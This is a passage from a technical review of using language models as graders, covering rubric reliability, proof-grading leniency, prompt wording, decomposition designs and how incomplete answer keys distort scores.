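A reliability of 0.466 with a spread of 0.043 implies judging noise with a standard deviation of about 0.046. With the same noise and the spread of 0.221 that Lin found on another group of questions, the formula gives a reliability of 0.96. Low reliability can therefore mean that the judges are noisy or that the answers are about equally good, and high reliability may be largely due to a few terrible answers. The judging noise is more useful than reliability for comparing two strong models, because their answers tend to be similar.

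Lin's conclusion that one judge is enough also depends on the statistic. The intraclass correlation was almost the same for the average pair of judges (0.923) as for all six together (0.922). But this version of it estimates the reliability of a single judge, whatever the size of the panel, so it shouldn't be expected to rise as judges are added. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.99 for the mean of six such judges, so six are more reliable than one, though one may be good enough here.

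### Length and family preference

Earlier studies of pairwise comparison found that judges prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. Lin found neither preference in rubric grading. Longer answers to the same question usually got higher marks, which at first looked like a clear bias. The median rank correlation between length and marks was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge.

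The comparison between models is evidence against a bias toward longer answers. Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, yet the two models' average scores were within 0.007 of each other. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long. Lin argues that longer answers to a given question score higher because they tend to meet more of the rubric's criteria. A correlation between length and score therefore isn't enough to show bias, including in the grading of explanations, because a complete explanation usually takes more words.

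Lin checked whether judges favored answers from their own model family. The average marks for the two families' answers differed by 0.012 with the GPT-5.6 Luna judges and by 0.003 with the Claude Sonnet 5 judges. With only one model from each family, Lin couldn't separate a preference for the judge's own family from a preference for one model's style.

The judges gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers an average of 0.990. Lin presents this as evidence that the scale is sound, but these are the easiest cases to grade. Judges that have the official answer in their prompt can recognise a copy of it without understanding the subject, and neither sheet tests whether they give a half-right explanation the right partial credit.

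The best writer averaged 0.934, so there were few chances to test whether judges can distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another, whether they had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance. The models may write equally well, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose. Only human markers could settle which is true.

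### Proofs, where the judge matters more

The contrary evidence comes from *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark of 272 university-level mathematical problems. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Experts with doctoral training graded each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs.

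Each problem had two rubrics. The expert rubric requires logical soundness and lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric reflects an undergraduate course and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. The human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs under the expert rubric. The table shows the pass rates of three judges. The figures for the course-specific rubric are calculated from the judges' published error rates.

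| Judge | Expert rubric | Course-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | about 68% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 89% |

Changing the rubric lowered the pass rate by 1 to 4 percentage points, while changing the judge could raise it by 18. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation with the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a judge's built-in standard for a good proof overrides the rubric's instructions on what to penalise.

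A judge's pass rate can also be close to the experts' even when it misgrades many proofs, because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the failed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. In Lin's study a blank sheet always scored zero, but here some solver models had timed out and returned only the problem statement and an error message, and GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave these responses 0.25 or 0.5. In one case it wrote that there was no mathematical argument and that the credit was for including the problem and formatting it correctly.

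Gonzalez and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for why some judges were lenient. Those judges were still lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of a score on the six-point scale. Family preference was negligible, as in Lin's study. In some runs the judges also wrote a critique, and they often described serious flaws but passed the proof anyway, so more room to reason wouldn't necessarily help.

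Formatting explained a little of the leniency. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Since all three graded the same proofs, proof quality can't explain the difference between the judges.

The evidence that judges are insensitive to the rubric is weaker than the evidence that judges differ. Human experts graded only with the expert rubric, so there are no human marks for working out how far scores should have fallen under the course-specific rubric. Even a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly might have given scores further from the human marks.

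The two rubrics also have much in common, despite their names. Gonzalez and colleagues print both for a problem about finding a path through a graph, and both require the same sequence of sets, proof by induction and inequality. The course-specific version mainly adds a list of allowed and forbidden tools. A proof that uses the standard approach should get the same mark under both rubrics, and only a proof that uses a forbidden theorem should score lower under the course-specific one.

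The rubric change affected some judges' grades. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 16.1% of the proofs that the experts had passed, up from 12.3%, and passed fewer of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick's grades barely changed. The overall response was small, and it remains unknown how much of that was because the judges failed to follow the rubric.

### Can both results be right?

The two studies' findings about the rubric are compatible. Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer, and Gonzalez and colleagues changed the rules but kept the required steps of the proof. In both cases the judge still had a description of a correct answer, and its scores hardly changed. Removing that description did affect scores in Lin's study, but Gonzalez and colleagues never tried it.

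The studies disagree mainly about how much the score depends on the judge. One likely reason is that the proof judges saw a rubric and a proof but had no complete reference proof to check it against. A reference proof would have helped only in part, because the experts gave full marks to valid proofs that used a different approach. To grade such a proof, a judge has to verify reasoning that the rubric doesn't contain. Lin's results without the official answer suggest that a judge's ability matters in this situation.

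Problem difficulty probably contributes too. Gonzalez and colleagues point to earlier work showing that judges fail on problems they can't solve themselves. In their own results, judges were most generous in combinatorics, where the solver models did badly. Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 too high there. In complex analysis, where the proofs were mostly good, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low.

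Part of that pattern arises because judges can overrate only flawed proofs and underrate only valid ones, so the balance between the two errors depends on the share of proofs that are valid. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates in every field would pass too many proofs in fields where fewer than about 76% are valid and too few in fields where more are. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the judges understand combinatorics less well than other fields.

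Reporting pass rates instead of average scores also enlarges the contrast between the studies. GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick differ by 16 points in pass rate but by only 0.07 in average score (0.830 and 0.901). If one judge tends to give 0.75 where another gives 0.9, the same proof fails with the first and passes with the second. Lin's twelve judges gave average scores between 0.845 and 0.889, a range of 0.04. The proof judges still differ more on this measure, but the difference between the studies is much smaller.

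The judges also come from different generations. Lin used models from 2026, and the two most lenient proof judges were older. Neither study varied the key, the difficulty and the judge's generation separately. A direct test would give the same judges the same proofs with and without a complete reference proof. If the judges agreed more closely when they had the reference proof, the key would be the explanation.

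This suggests that most current judges should give an explanation similar marks when the criteria specify the required content, as in the ice rubric. The choice of judge is likely to matter much more when a criterion is only "the reasoning is sound".

### One call or several

An evaluator can also give the judge the whole rubric in one prompt, split it over several calls, or have a model rewrite it first. In April 2026, the American research organisation RAND compared five such designs in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested them on four sets of material that experts had already graded: persuasive school essays, responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), written biology answers (BioTAQ) and records of a model trying to order DNA (TwistDNA).

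The simplest design, the single rubric, puts the instructions, the scale and the whole rubric in one prompt. The list-of-items design checks each required element in a separate call and adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, a model turns the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, with weights tuned on artificial examples. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed. In prompt optimisation, the program DSPy searches for a better prompt.

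The headline result for the single rubric, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in grading error, measures the effect of using a better judge model. The baselines, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, were weaker judges that also used the single rubric. The appendix compares the designs, and the table gives the error from that comparison as a share of the scale, averaged over the five judges (Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o).

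| Task | Single rubric | Split into parts | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.129 | 0.156 (decomposition) | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | 0.257 (decomposition) | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| BioTAQ | 0.168 | 0.146 (list of items) | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| TwistDNA | 0.058 | 0.092 (list of items) | 0.117 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four tasks. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements, checking them one at a time did better. Most of that gain came from the weaker judges, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, but GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, so most of these differences are within the margin of error.

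The list-of-items design, the closest in RAND's comparison to Autorubric's separate call for each criterion, had no consistent advantage in accuracy.

The results for the more elaborate designs are weaker evidence about splitting or rewriting in general. Criteria decomposition changed several things at once, because a model rewrote the criteria and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples that may not have resembled real answers. One of the optimised prompts may have been broken. On TwistDNA, four judges using DSPy all had an error of exactly 0.188, as would happen if the prompt made them all return the same score for every record. None of the judges were reasoning models, and all are now old.

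### Whole texts or pieces

The evidence on dividing the text points the opposite way from the evidence on dividing the rubric. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search for information and write long reports. They took an agent's report or the record of its work and had a model plant one error, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. Two annotators confirmed that the error was present in the altered version and absent from the original. The judge passed the test if it gave the original a higher score.

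The May 2026 study compared judges that scored the whole text with judges that scored only the piece containing the change. These are the percentages of planted errors that two of the judges detected when scoring with a rubric.

| Judge | Work record, whole | Work record, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

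Scoring a piece of the text worked better than scoring the whole in all 16 comparisons, across four judges, both kinds of text, and prompts with and without a rubric. The gains ranged from 3 to 34 points. In a long text, one error among many sound statements has little effect on an overall mark. But some faults are visible only in the whole text, and the judges were better at noticing a gradual drift off topic when they read all of it.

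The gain is partly due to the test's design. When the judge scored one step of a work record, the prompt showed it the altered step and what came before, so the judge didn't have to find which step had been altered. In normal use, an evaluator would have to grade every step, including dozens of sound ones that it could wrongly flag.

Ties also counted as failures. Qwen3-32B detected none of the errors in the whole work records, probably because it gave both versions the same score. If it had picked between them at random, it would have been right about half the time. A low percentage in this test can therefore result from a coarse scoring scale or from a judge that misses the error.

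The same problem complicates the results for rubrics. A rubric always helped with the reports, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection by 33.7 points when the model was given a single passage. With work records the effects were mixed, and Qwen3-32B did worse with a rubric when given a single step. For whole records, judges gave one mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, but with a rubric they gave four marks from 1 to 5, which were averaged. The average can take 17 values instead of 10, so ties are less likely. Some of the rubric's benefit may come from this finer scale, and the experiment doesn't separate the scale's effect from the rubric's.

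Wang and colleagues and RAND also measured different things. RAND measured how close a score was to an expert's, and a single planted error might barely change an expert's overall mark. An explanation of a few sentences has little text to divide, but for a report of several pages, it makes sense to grade passages separately for local errors and then grade the whole for relevance and structure.

### One sentence in the prompt

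Habibullah and colleagues found the largest effect of prompt wording. In their September 2026 study, they ran 171 model-prompt combinations on the computer-vision exam, using both closed and open-weights models. The normal prompt began by calling the judge "a strict but fair teaching assistant". Another version called it harsh and added instructions to award the lowest defensible score for work that was incomplete, buggy or at odds with the rubric, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

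With the harsh version, 14 of the 17 open-weights models had an average error of 8 points or more out of 35, about three times the gap between two human graders. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, gave every student zero, and a third, GLM-4-9B, gave an average of 0.56 points. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller errors.

The harsh tone did not cause the problem. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "strict", "rigorous" or "fair" and kept the two instructions, the error of the five models they tested changed by only about 1 to 2 points. Mistral-Small-24B still failed to grade with "fair" in the prompt. When they kept the harsh description and removed the instructions, three models stayed within 2 points of their normal error. The ban on partial credit alone made two of these three give nearly everyone zero.

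The ban contradicts the rubric's instruction to award partial credit, and the conflict was visible in some models' output. In two runs that Habibullah and colleagues checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had a written rationale that listed partial credit. Anyone reading only the rationales would have thought these students had earned points.

But the conflict can't be the whole explanation. If it were, removing the breakdown of points from the prompt should have reduced the damage. Instead, it made the damage worse in all five model families tested. The judge also never ran the code, so it had to guess whether a task "does not run correctly", and a student could lose every point if it guessed wrong.

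Closed models were less affected, but their errors also rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error went from 1.86 to 2.75 points, GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. None of them stopped grading, but GPT-5.5's error, which had been smaller than the gap between two human graders, became much larger than that gap.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh prompt made ten of the 17 open-weights models worse at marking and seven better. Most of them had marked this exam too generously with the normal prompt, and the harsh prompt offset some of that generosity. It only lowered the marks, which improves accuracy only when they were too high, but a developer who tested it on this exam alone might conclude that it had made some models better judges.

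The researchers largely removed this sensitivity by fine-tuning five small open-weights models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. Afterwards, the harsh prompts changed the average error by at most 0.32 points, and every model agreed with the human graders at least as well as the graders agreed with each other.

This experiment also helps explain why the rubric change in *QEDBENCH* had a weak effect. A ban on partial credit can lower a whole class's marks because it applies to every imperfect submission, whereas a ban on advanced theorems applies only to proofs that use them. Even if judges follow both instructions equally well, the first may change scores much more than the second.

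There is less evidence about the grading scale. The pass-or-fail test with proofs shows that a simpler scale doesn't stop a judge from being lenient. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models agreed most closely with humans on a scale from 0 to 5. Lin's software rounds each mark to the nearest level that the rubric defines, which changed only 1 of the 3,456 verdicts.

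### Tested choices and customary ones

Showing the judge a correct answer, when one exists, has the best support. In both Lin's experiment and the Gemini Flash-Lite comparison, only the material in the prompt changed, and scores rose when the answer was missing. The case against telling a judge to withhold credit is also strong, at least for open-weights models not trained for the task. Controlled evidence also supports grading a long text in pieces, but only for detecting errors whose locations the researchers already knew.

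Judging one criterion per call is common, but the evidence for it is mixed. It may help a weak judge with a long list of criteria, and separate verdicts make a score easier to audit, but RAND's results give no reason to expect it to make a strong judge more accurate. Asking the judge for its reasoning before its verdict is also common, again with mixed evidence. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning increased the benefit of a rubric mainly for strong judges grading final reports.

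Much of the rest of the evaluator's design follows custom. Rao and Callison-Burch built Autorubric partly because the techniques of rubric grading were scattered across papers that used inconsistent terms. None of the experiments in this section separately tested how many points a criterion should carry, whether a middle level helps, how to treat "cannot assess", or whether a score may fall below zero. RAND's criteria decomposition adjusted weights, but only together with everything else it changed.

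These untested choices can affect a score more than the choice of judge does. When Lin replaced the two most expensive of the six judges with the two cheapest, an answer's score changed by 0.019 on average. Swapping the points for density and molecular structure in the ice rubric would lower the example answer's score from 0.67 to 0.50, even with the same verdicts.

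## What happens to correct answers that the key does not list?

Judges grade more reliably when they are given a correct answer, but many questions have more correct answers than the key lists. If a question asks for three cities in Europe and the key lists "Paris, Rome and Berlin", the key doesn't help the judge much with "Madrid, Vienna and Oslo". The judge has to decide whether such an answer is wrong or correct but missing from the key.

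A correct answer can fail to match the key in several ways. It may differ only in wording, as when the earlier ice answer said "weighs less than the same volume" instead of "less dense". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives other examples from general-knowledge questions. One question asked where in Australia the comedy character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The key listed Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so the correct answer "Melbourne" was less specific than the key. Another asked for the largest city in Ohio, and the key still listed Cleveland, although Columbus has overtaken it. A third asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the key gave only the end. An answer can also rest on a different reading of the question, and an explanation can reach the right conclusion through reasoning that the rubric's author didn't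 think of.

### A finer scale than right and wrong

Researchers knew about this problem before language models became common judges. In *Tomayto, Tomahto* (2022), Bulian and colleagues proposed accepting any answer that contains everything required and adds nothing misleading. Kamalloo and colleagues found in 2023 that exact match and word overlap underestimated the accuracy of newer language models by more than 50%. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and replaces the choice between right and wrong with eight classes. The table lists them from most to least correct, with examples for the question about three European cities.

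| Class | Example when the key is "Paris, Rome and Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Berlin |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Germany |
| Alternative-correct | Madrid, Vienna and Oslo |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Berlin, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Berlin and Tokyo |
| Invalid | Tokyo, Lima and Cairo |
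| Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe |

Exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers rank about equally. Yotkova and colleagues let users reorder neighbouring classes, for example if brevity matters more than completeness for a task. The two overinclusive classes matter most for explanations, which nearly always include more than the key does. They distinguish an explanation with correct extra detail from one with an invented fact.

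The classes describe how an answer relates to the reference, so they work only if the reference is right. With the outdated key for Ohio, the correct answer "Columbus" contradicts the reference and falls into the lowest class.

Yotkova and colleagues also built a grader, CAP, to follow this order. It turns the reference and the answer into full statements and uses a small language model to estimate whether each implies the other. In clear-cut cases, a statement gets 1 if the other implies it, 0 if the other contradicts it, and 0.3 if the other does neither. Whether the reference implies the answer makes up 85% of the score, and whether the answer implies the reference makes up 15%. On about 7,800 short answers to school and university questions, CAP scored the more correct of two answers higher 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the best of five older measures.

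CAP's formula also shows the limits of comparing an answer with a reference, since recognising a correct alternative takes knowledge that the reference doesn't contain. "Madrid, Vienna and Oslo" neither follows from the reference nor contradicts it, so it would score 0.30. The incomplete "Paris and Rome" would score 0.895 (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3) because it follows from the reference, while the full answer with a correct extra detail would score only 0.405.

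### How many correct answers graders reject

Feng and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B general-knowledge questions. People checked a test set of the answers and found 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the correct ones, or 42%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing a reference answer, rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

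A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it can still reject correct answers that the references omit. On 624 answers from Feng and colleagues' development data, a judge that was given only the references and labelled each answer correct or incorrect wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues also checked the labels in EVOUNA, a 2023 dataset of answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The labels record whether an answer agrees with the references. The researchers sampled about equal numbers of answers labelled correct and incorrect, and annotators looked up the facts themselves. About 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with the key is therefore much stronger evidence that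 an answer is right than the lack of a match is that it is wrong.

### Equal models with unequal scores

A key may match one model's correct answers better than another's, so equally good models may get different scores. If a grader rejected the same share of every model's correct answers, scores would be too low, but those models would still tie.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of the questions correctly. The key lists 95% of A's correct answers and 85% of B's. The judge accepts every listed answer, 40% of the correct answers that the key omits, and no wrong answers. The scores are

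$$A: \; 0.80 \times (0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40) = 0.776$$

$$B: \; 0.80 \times (0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.40) = 0.728$$

Model A appears 4.8 percentage points better, although the two models are equally accurate. Model B would have to be right 85.3% of the time to match Model A's score.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this gap. It is about 95.2% if the judge marks equal numbers of answers from the two models. More questions wouldn't remove the gap, because it doesn't come from chance. A statistical correction removes the gap only if it accounts for the judge's different sensitivity on each model's answers, here 0.97 for A and 0.91 for B.

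For two models with the same true accuracy $a$, let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the shares of their correct answers that the key lists, and let $u$ be the share of correct unlisted answers that the judge accepts. The false gap is

$$a\,(1 - u)\,(c_A - c_B)$$

The gap disappears if the key covers both models equally well or if the judge accepts every correct unlisted answer. Raising $u$ from 40% to 80% would reduce the gap in the example from 4.8 points to 1.6.

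The 40% figure is invented, but real judges can do worse. Feng and colleagues collected 26 correct answers that were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also had relevant facts.

Coverage can differ between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A model with newer knowledge may answer "Columbus" where an older one gives the same wrong answer as the key. Models also differ in which of several correct forms they tend to use. *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight et al., 2026) tested 11 model configurations on riddles about local cultures, including 962 clues with more than one accepted answer. Telling the models each answer's length raised their agreement with the reference by 22.8 points, but by only 8.4 points when the listed alternatives also counted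 as correct.

Much of the larger gain seems to have come from choosing the expected form. For example, GPT-5.5 changed "Coca-Cola" to "Coke" when the prompt gave the length. The list of alternatives is incomplete, so the two figures only roughly separate the effect of form from that of knowledge. But they show that describing the expected form in the prompt can raise a score considerably without adding to the model's knowledge.

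### Why the placement of errors matters

Feng and colleagues derived a formula for how grading errors distort comparisons between ways of stating a model's confidence in its answers. The confidence a model reports is often too high or too low, so developers fit corrections to it, using answers that a grader has already marked, and keep the version with the lowest Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the mark, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

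Let versions $a$ and $b$ give answer $i$ the confidences $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$, and let $\ell_i$ be the answer's mark. Over $n$ answers, the difference between their Brier scores is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[(p_{ai} - \ell_i)^2 - (p_{bi} - \ell_i)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_{ai}^2 - p_{bi}^2 - 2\ell_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})\right]$$

A negative difference favours version $a$. The squares $\ell_i^2$ have cancelled, so the mark appears only in the last term. Now let $Y_i$ be the human mark and $s_i$ the grader's mark. Subtracting the difference under human marks from the difference under the grader's marks removes everything else:

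$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

A grading error affects the comparison in proportion to the gap between the two versions' confidence in the answer, so it has no effect when their confidence is equal. Otherwise, marking a correct answer wrong always favours the version with less confidence in that answer.

In one case, a model gave a correct answer 100% confidence and a corrected version gave it 72%. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so the error was −1. The gap between the two confidences was −0.28. The answer therefore contributed −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 to the sum, which favoured the corrected version.

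All of exact match's errors on the 141 test answers were false rejections, so they tended to skew the comparison in one direction. The chosen versions were 0.239 better than the models' original confidence when judged by exact-match marks, but 0.103 worse when judged by human marks. With the chosen versions, a system that gave only answers with at least 80% confidence would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones. On 255 new questions, the chosen version was again worse by human marks, but the difference was only 0.017 and could have been chance.

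The researchers also tested whether it mattered which answers the judge's errors fell on, apart from how large the errors were. A judge with a five-point scale had led to the wrong choice of version for Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of quiz questions. They shuffled this judge's errors among answers with the same human mark, which changed where the errors fell but not their sizes. Only 8.2% of the shuffles still led to the wrong choice.

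For two models' average scores, the reported gap is the true gap plus the difference between the grader's average errors on the two models. In the example above, those errors are −0.024 for A and −0.072 for B, and their difference accounts for the whole 4.8 points. Averaging several runs of the judge won't reduce these errors if it rejects the same unlisted answers every time.

### An incomplete key is better than none

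Despite these problems, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that grading is much more accurate with a key than when the judge decides what is correct. They compared judges that had to decide whether an answer was correct with judges that did answer matching, which means deciding only whether the answer meant the same as a reference.

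On mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the program, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.98 when it matched answers to a reference but only 0.72 when it had no reference. Scott's pi corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does. Qwen3-1.7B, a model several hundred times smaller, reached 0.97 with a reference. On two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models that matched answers to a reference agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

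Chandak and colleagues' results give little evidence about what happens to correct answers missing from the key. The researchers kept fewer than half of the exam questions, only those that both human graders thought had a single correct answer. The human graders also marked against the key, so if it omitted a correct answer, a human and a judge could both reject that answer, and the study would count this as agreement. The researchers limit their conclusion to questions with one correct answer.

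They also point out that some answers are easier to check directly than to match to the key. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a judge can look for a loop. Deciding whether a large network has the same structure as the one in the key can be much harder, and a network with a different structure may be just as good.

### Adding facts to the key

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built, uses the key to grade answers that match it and Wikipedia to help grade the rest. Given the question, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches. In a second call, it turns the passages found into a short note of relevant facts or a statement that they don't settle the question. The model isn't given the answer in either call, so it can't search for evidence to suit that answer, and the same note can be used for every answer to the question.

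The judge then fills in a form, in this order:

1. It decides whether the answer commits to one claim.
2. It compares the claim with the references.
3. If they don't match, it decides whether the note supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. If the claim differs from the references and the note leaves it open, it relies on its own knowledge.
5. It checks for a false statement about the thing the question asks.

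A program turns the form into a score. A match gets 1, and so does an unlisted answer that the note supports. An answer that the note contradicts gets 0. When the note neither supports nor contradicts the answer, a less specific answer gets 0.85 and a partial one gets 0.6. A different answer gets 0.75 if the judge thinks it is correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 if the judge thinks it is wrong. A false statement about the thing asked reduces the score to a quarter of its value. The result makes up 90% of the final score. The other 10% comes from the judge's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker would be to accept the answer.

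With the outdated Ohio key, a judge that saw only the references gave "Columbus" zero. FactForm gave it 1.00, because the note supported it.

Feng and colleagues finalized FactForm's design before testing it on 998 new EVOUNA answers. Annotators checked 400 of these answers and judged 272 correct and 112 incorrect. All the language-model graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table also includes BEM, a small answer-matching model that Bulian and colleagues released with their 2022 paper.

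| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.854 |
| Judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

FactForm withheld about half as much credit from correct answers as the five-point judge did, but it gave more credit to wrong answers than the two-verdict judge. The two annotators disagreed on some answers (kappa 0.74), but FactForm stayed ahead whichever annotator's labels the researchers used for those answers.

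The retrieved facts explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the note, FactForm withheld 0.115 from correct answers, still much less than the other judges did. Much of the gain seems to have come from letting the judge use its own knowledge to accept answers missing from the references.

FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, roughly four times as much as a judge given only the references ($0.0008). The searches left 212 of the 998 questions unsettled, and a loosely worded note could lead to a wrong grade. On a question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, FactForm accepted the wrong answer "9" because the note described a gale as spanning 8 and 9.

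If the key is complete and up to date, the extra work may not be worthwhile. On answers that EVOUNA had labelled correct, the judge with two verdicts made fewer errors than FactForm. FactForm's advantage may also depend on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error on the 285 answers that every grader had scored was 0.071, against about 0.05 for the judges that saw only the references, though the difference could be chance. Feng and colleagues tested only short factual answers in English, and an explanation with several claims would probably need evidence for each one.

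### Two defensible keys

A score can also depend on which of several reasonable keys the evaluator uses. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) measured this in *Same Output, Different Gold*, using a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service messages in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked nearly every message, and a mostly automatic process combined their work into the official key. Experts had marked 2,628 of the messages from scratch, which provided a second key. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's work against both keys as if it were a model's output, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

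| | Official key | Expert key |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 |

Changing the key lowered A's score by 4.95 points and B's by 2.00, so A's margin over B fell by 2.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87). In Hindi, A led by 3.97 points with the official key and trailed by 1.30 with the expert key, although the 1.30-point difference could be due to chance.

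The cause was an undocumented default that kept A's version 98.7% of the time when the annotators disagreed and nobody resolved the dispute, so part of the official key was a copy of A's work. A had almost no lead on the 135 messages where the official key was not copied from either annotator, but this sample is too small to show whether a neutral process would have removed the effect.

The study scored human annotators marking pieces of text, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to explanations. The same kind of bias could still arise if one model drafts the reference explanation. Similar models may tend to make the same points, and the key would cover more of their correct answers than of other models'.

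### Questions with more than one reading

Sometimes the key is correct but the question doesn't make clear what kind of answer it requires. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice questions into open-form ones by removing the options, some of which had made this clear. Three questions, for example, asked for an incorrect statement. Without the options, the models made up their own false statements, which answered the questions as worded but didn't match the key.

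Six medical experts marked answers from four models, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the same answers using the official answer as a reference. The researchers excluded one expert whose marks on control questions differed from the others'. On the remaining 743 marks, the kappa between the experts and the judge was 0.649. The judge accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220, so correct answers missing from the key didn't make the judge too strict overall.

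A senior physician then examined 74 disagreements in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In three cases, the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. The physician looked for six patterns in the other 71, and an answer could show more than one.

| Pattern | Cases | Expert accepted, judges rejected | Expert rejected, judges accepted |
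|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Non-existent medical term | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Misused medical term | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Misspelled medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The experts usually accepted answers that fit the question as worded, but the judges rejected them because they didn't match the key. The judges were also too lenient about errors in parts of the answer that the key didn't cover.

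The table doesn't show how common each pattern is among all answers, because it includes only cases where an expert disagreed with every judge. Without the excluded expert's marks, 43 cases remain, and the number of different readings falls from 20 to 7. The experts accepted all seven, so experts and judges still differ, but how often is uncertain.

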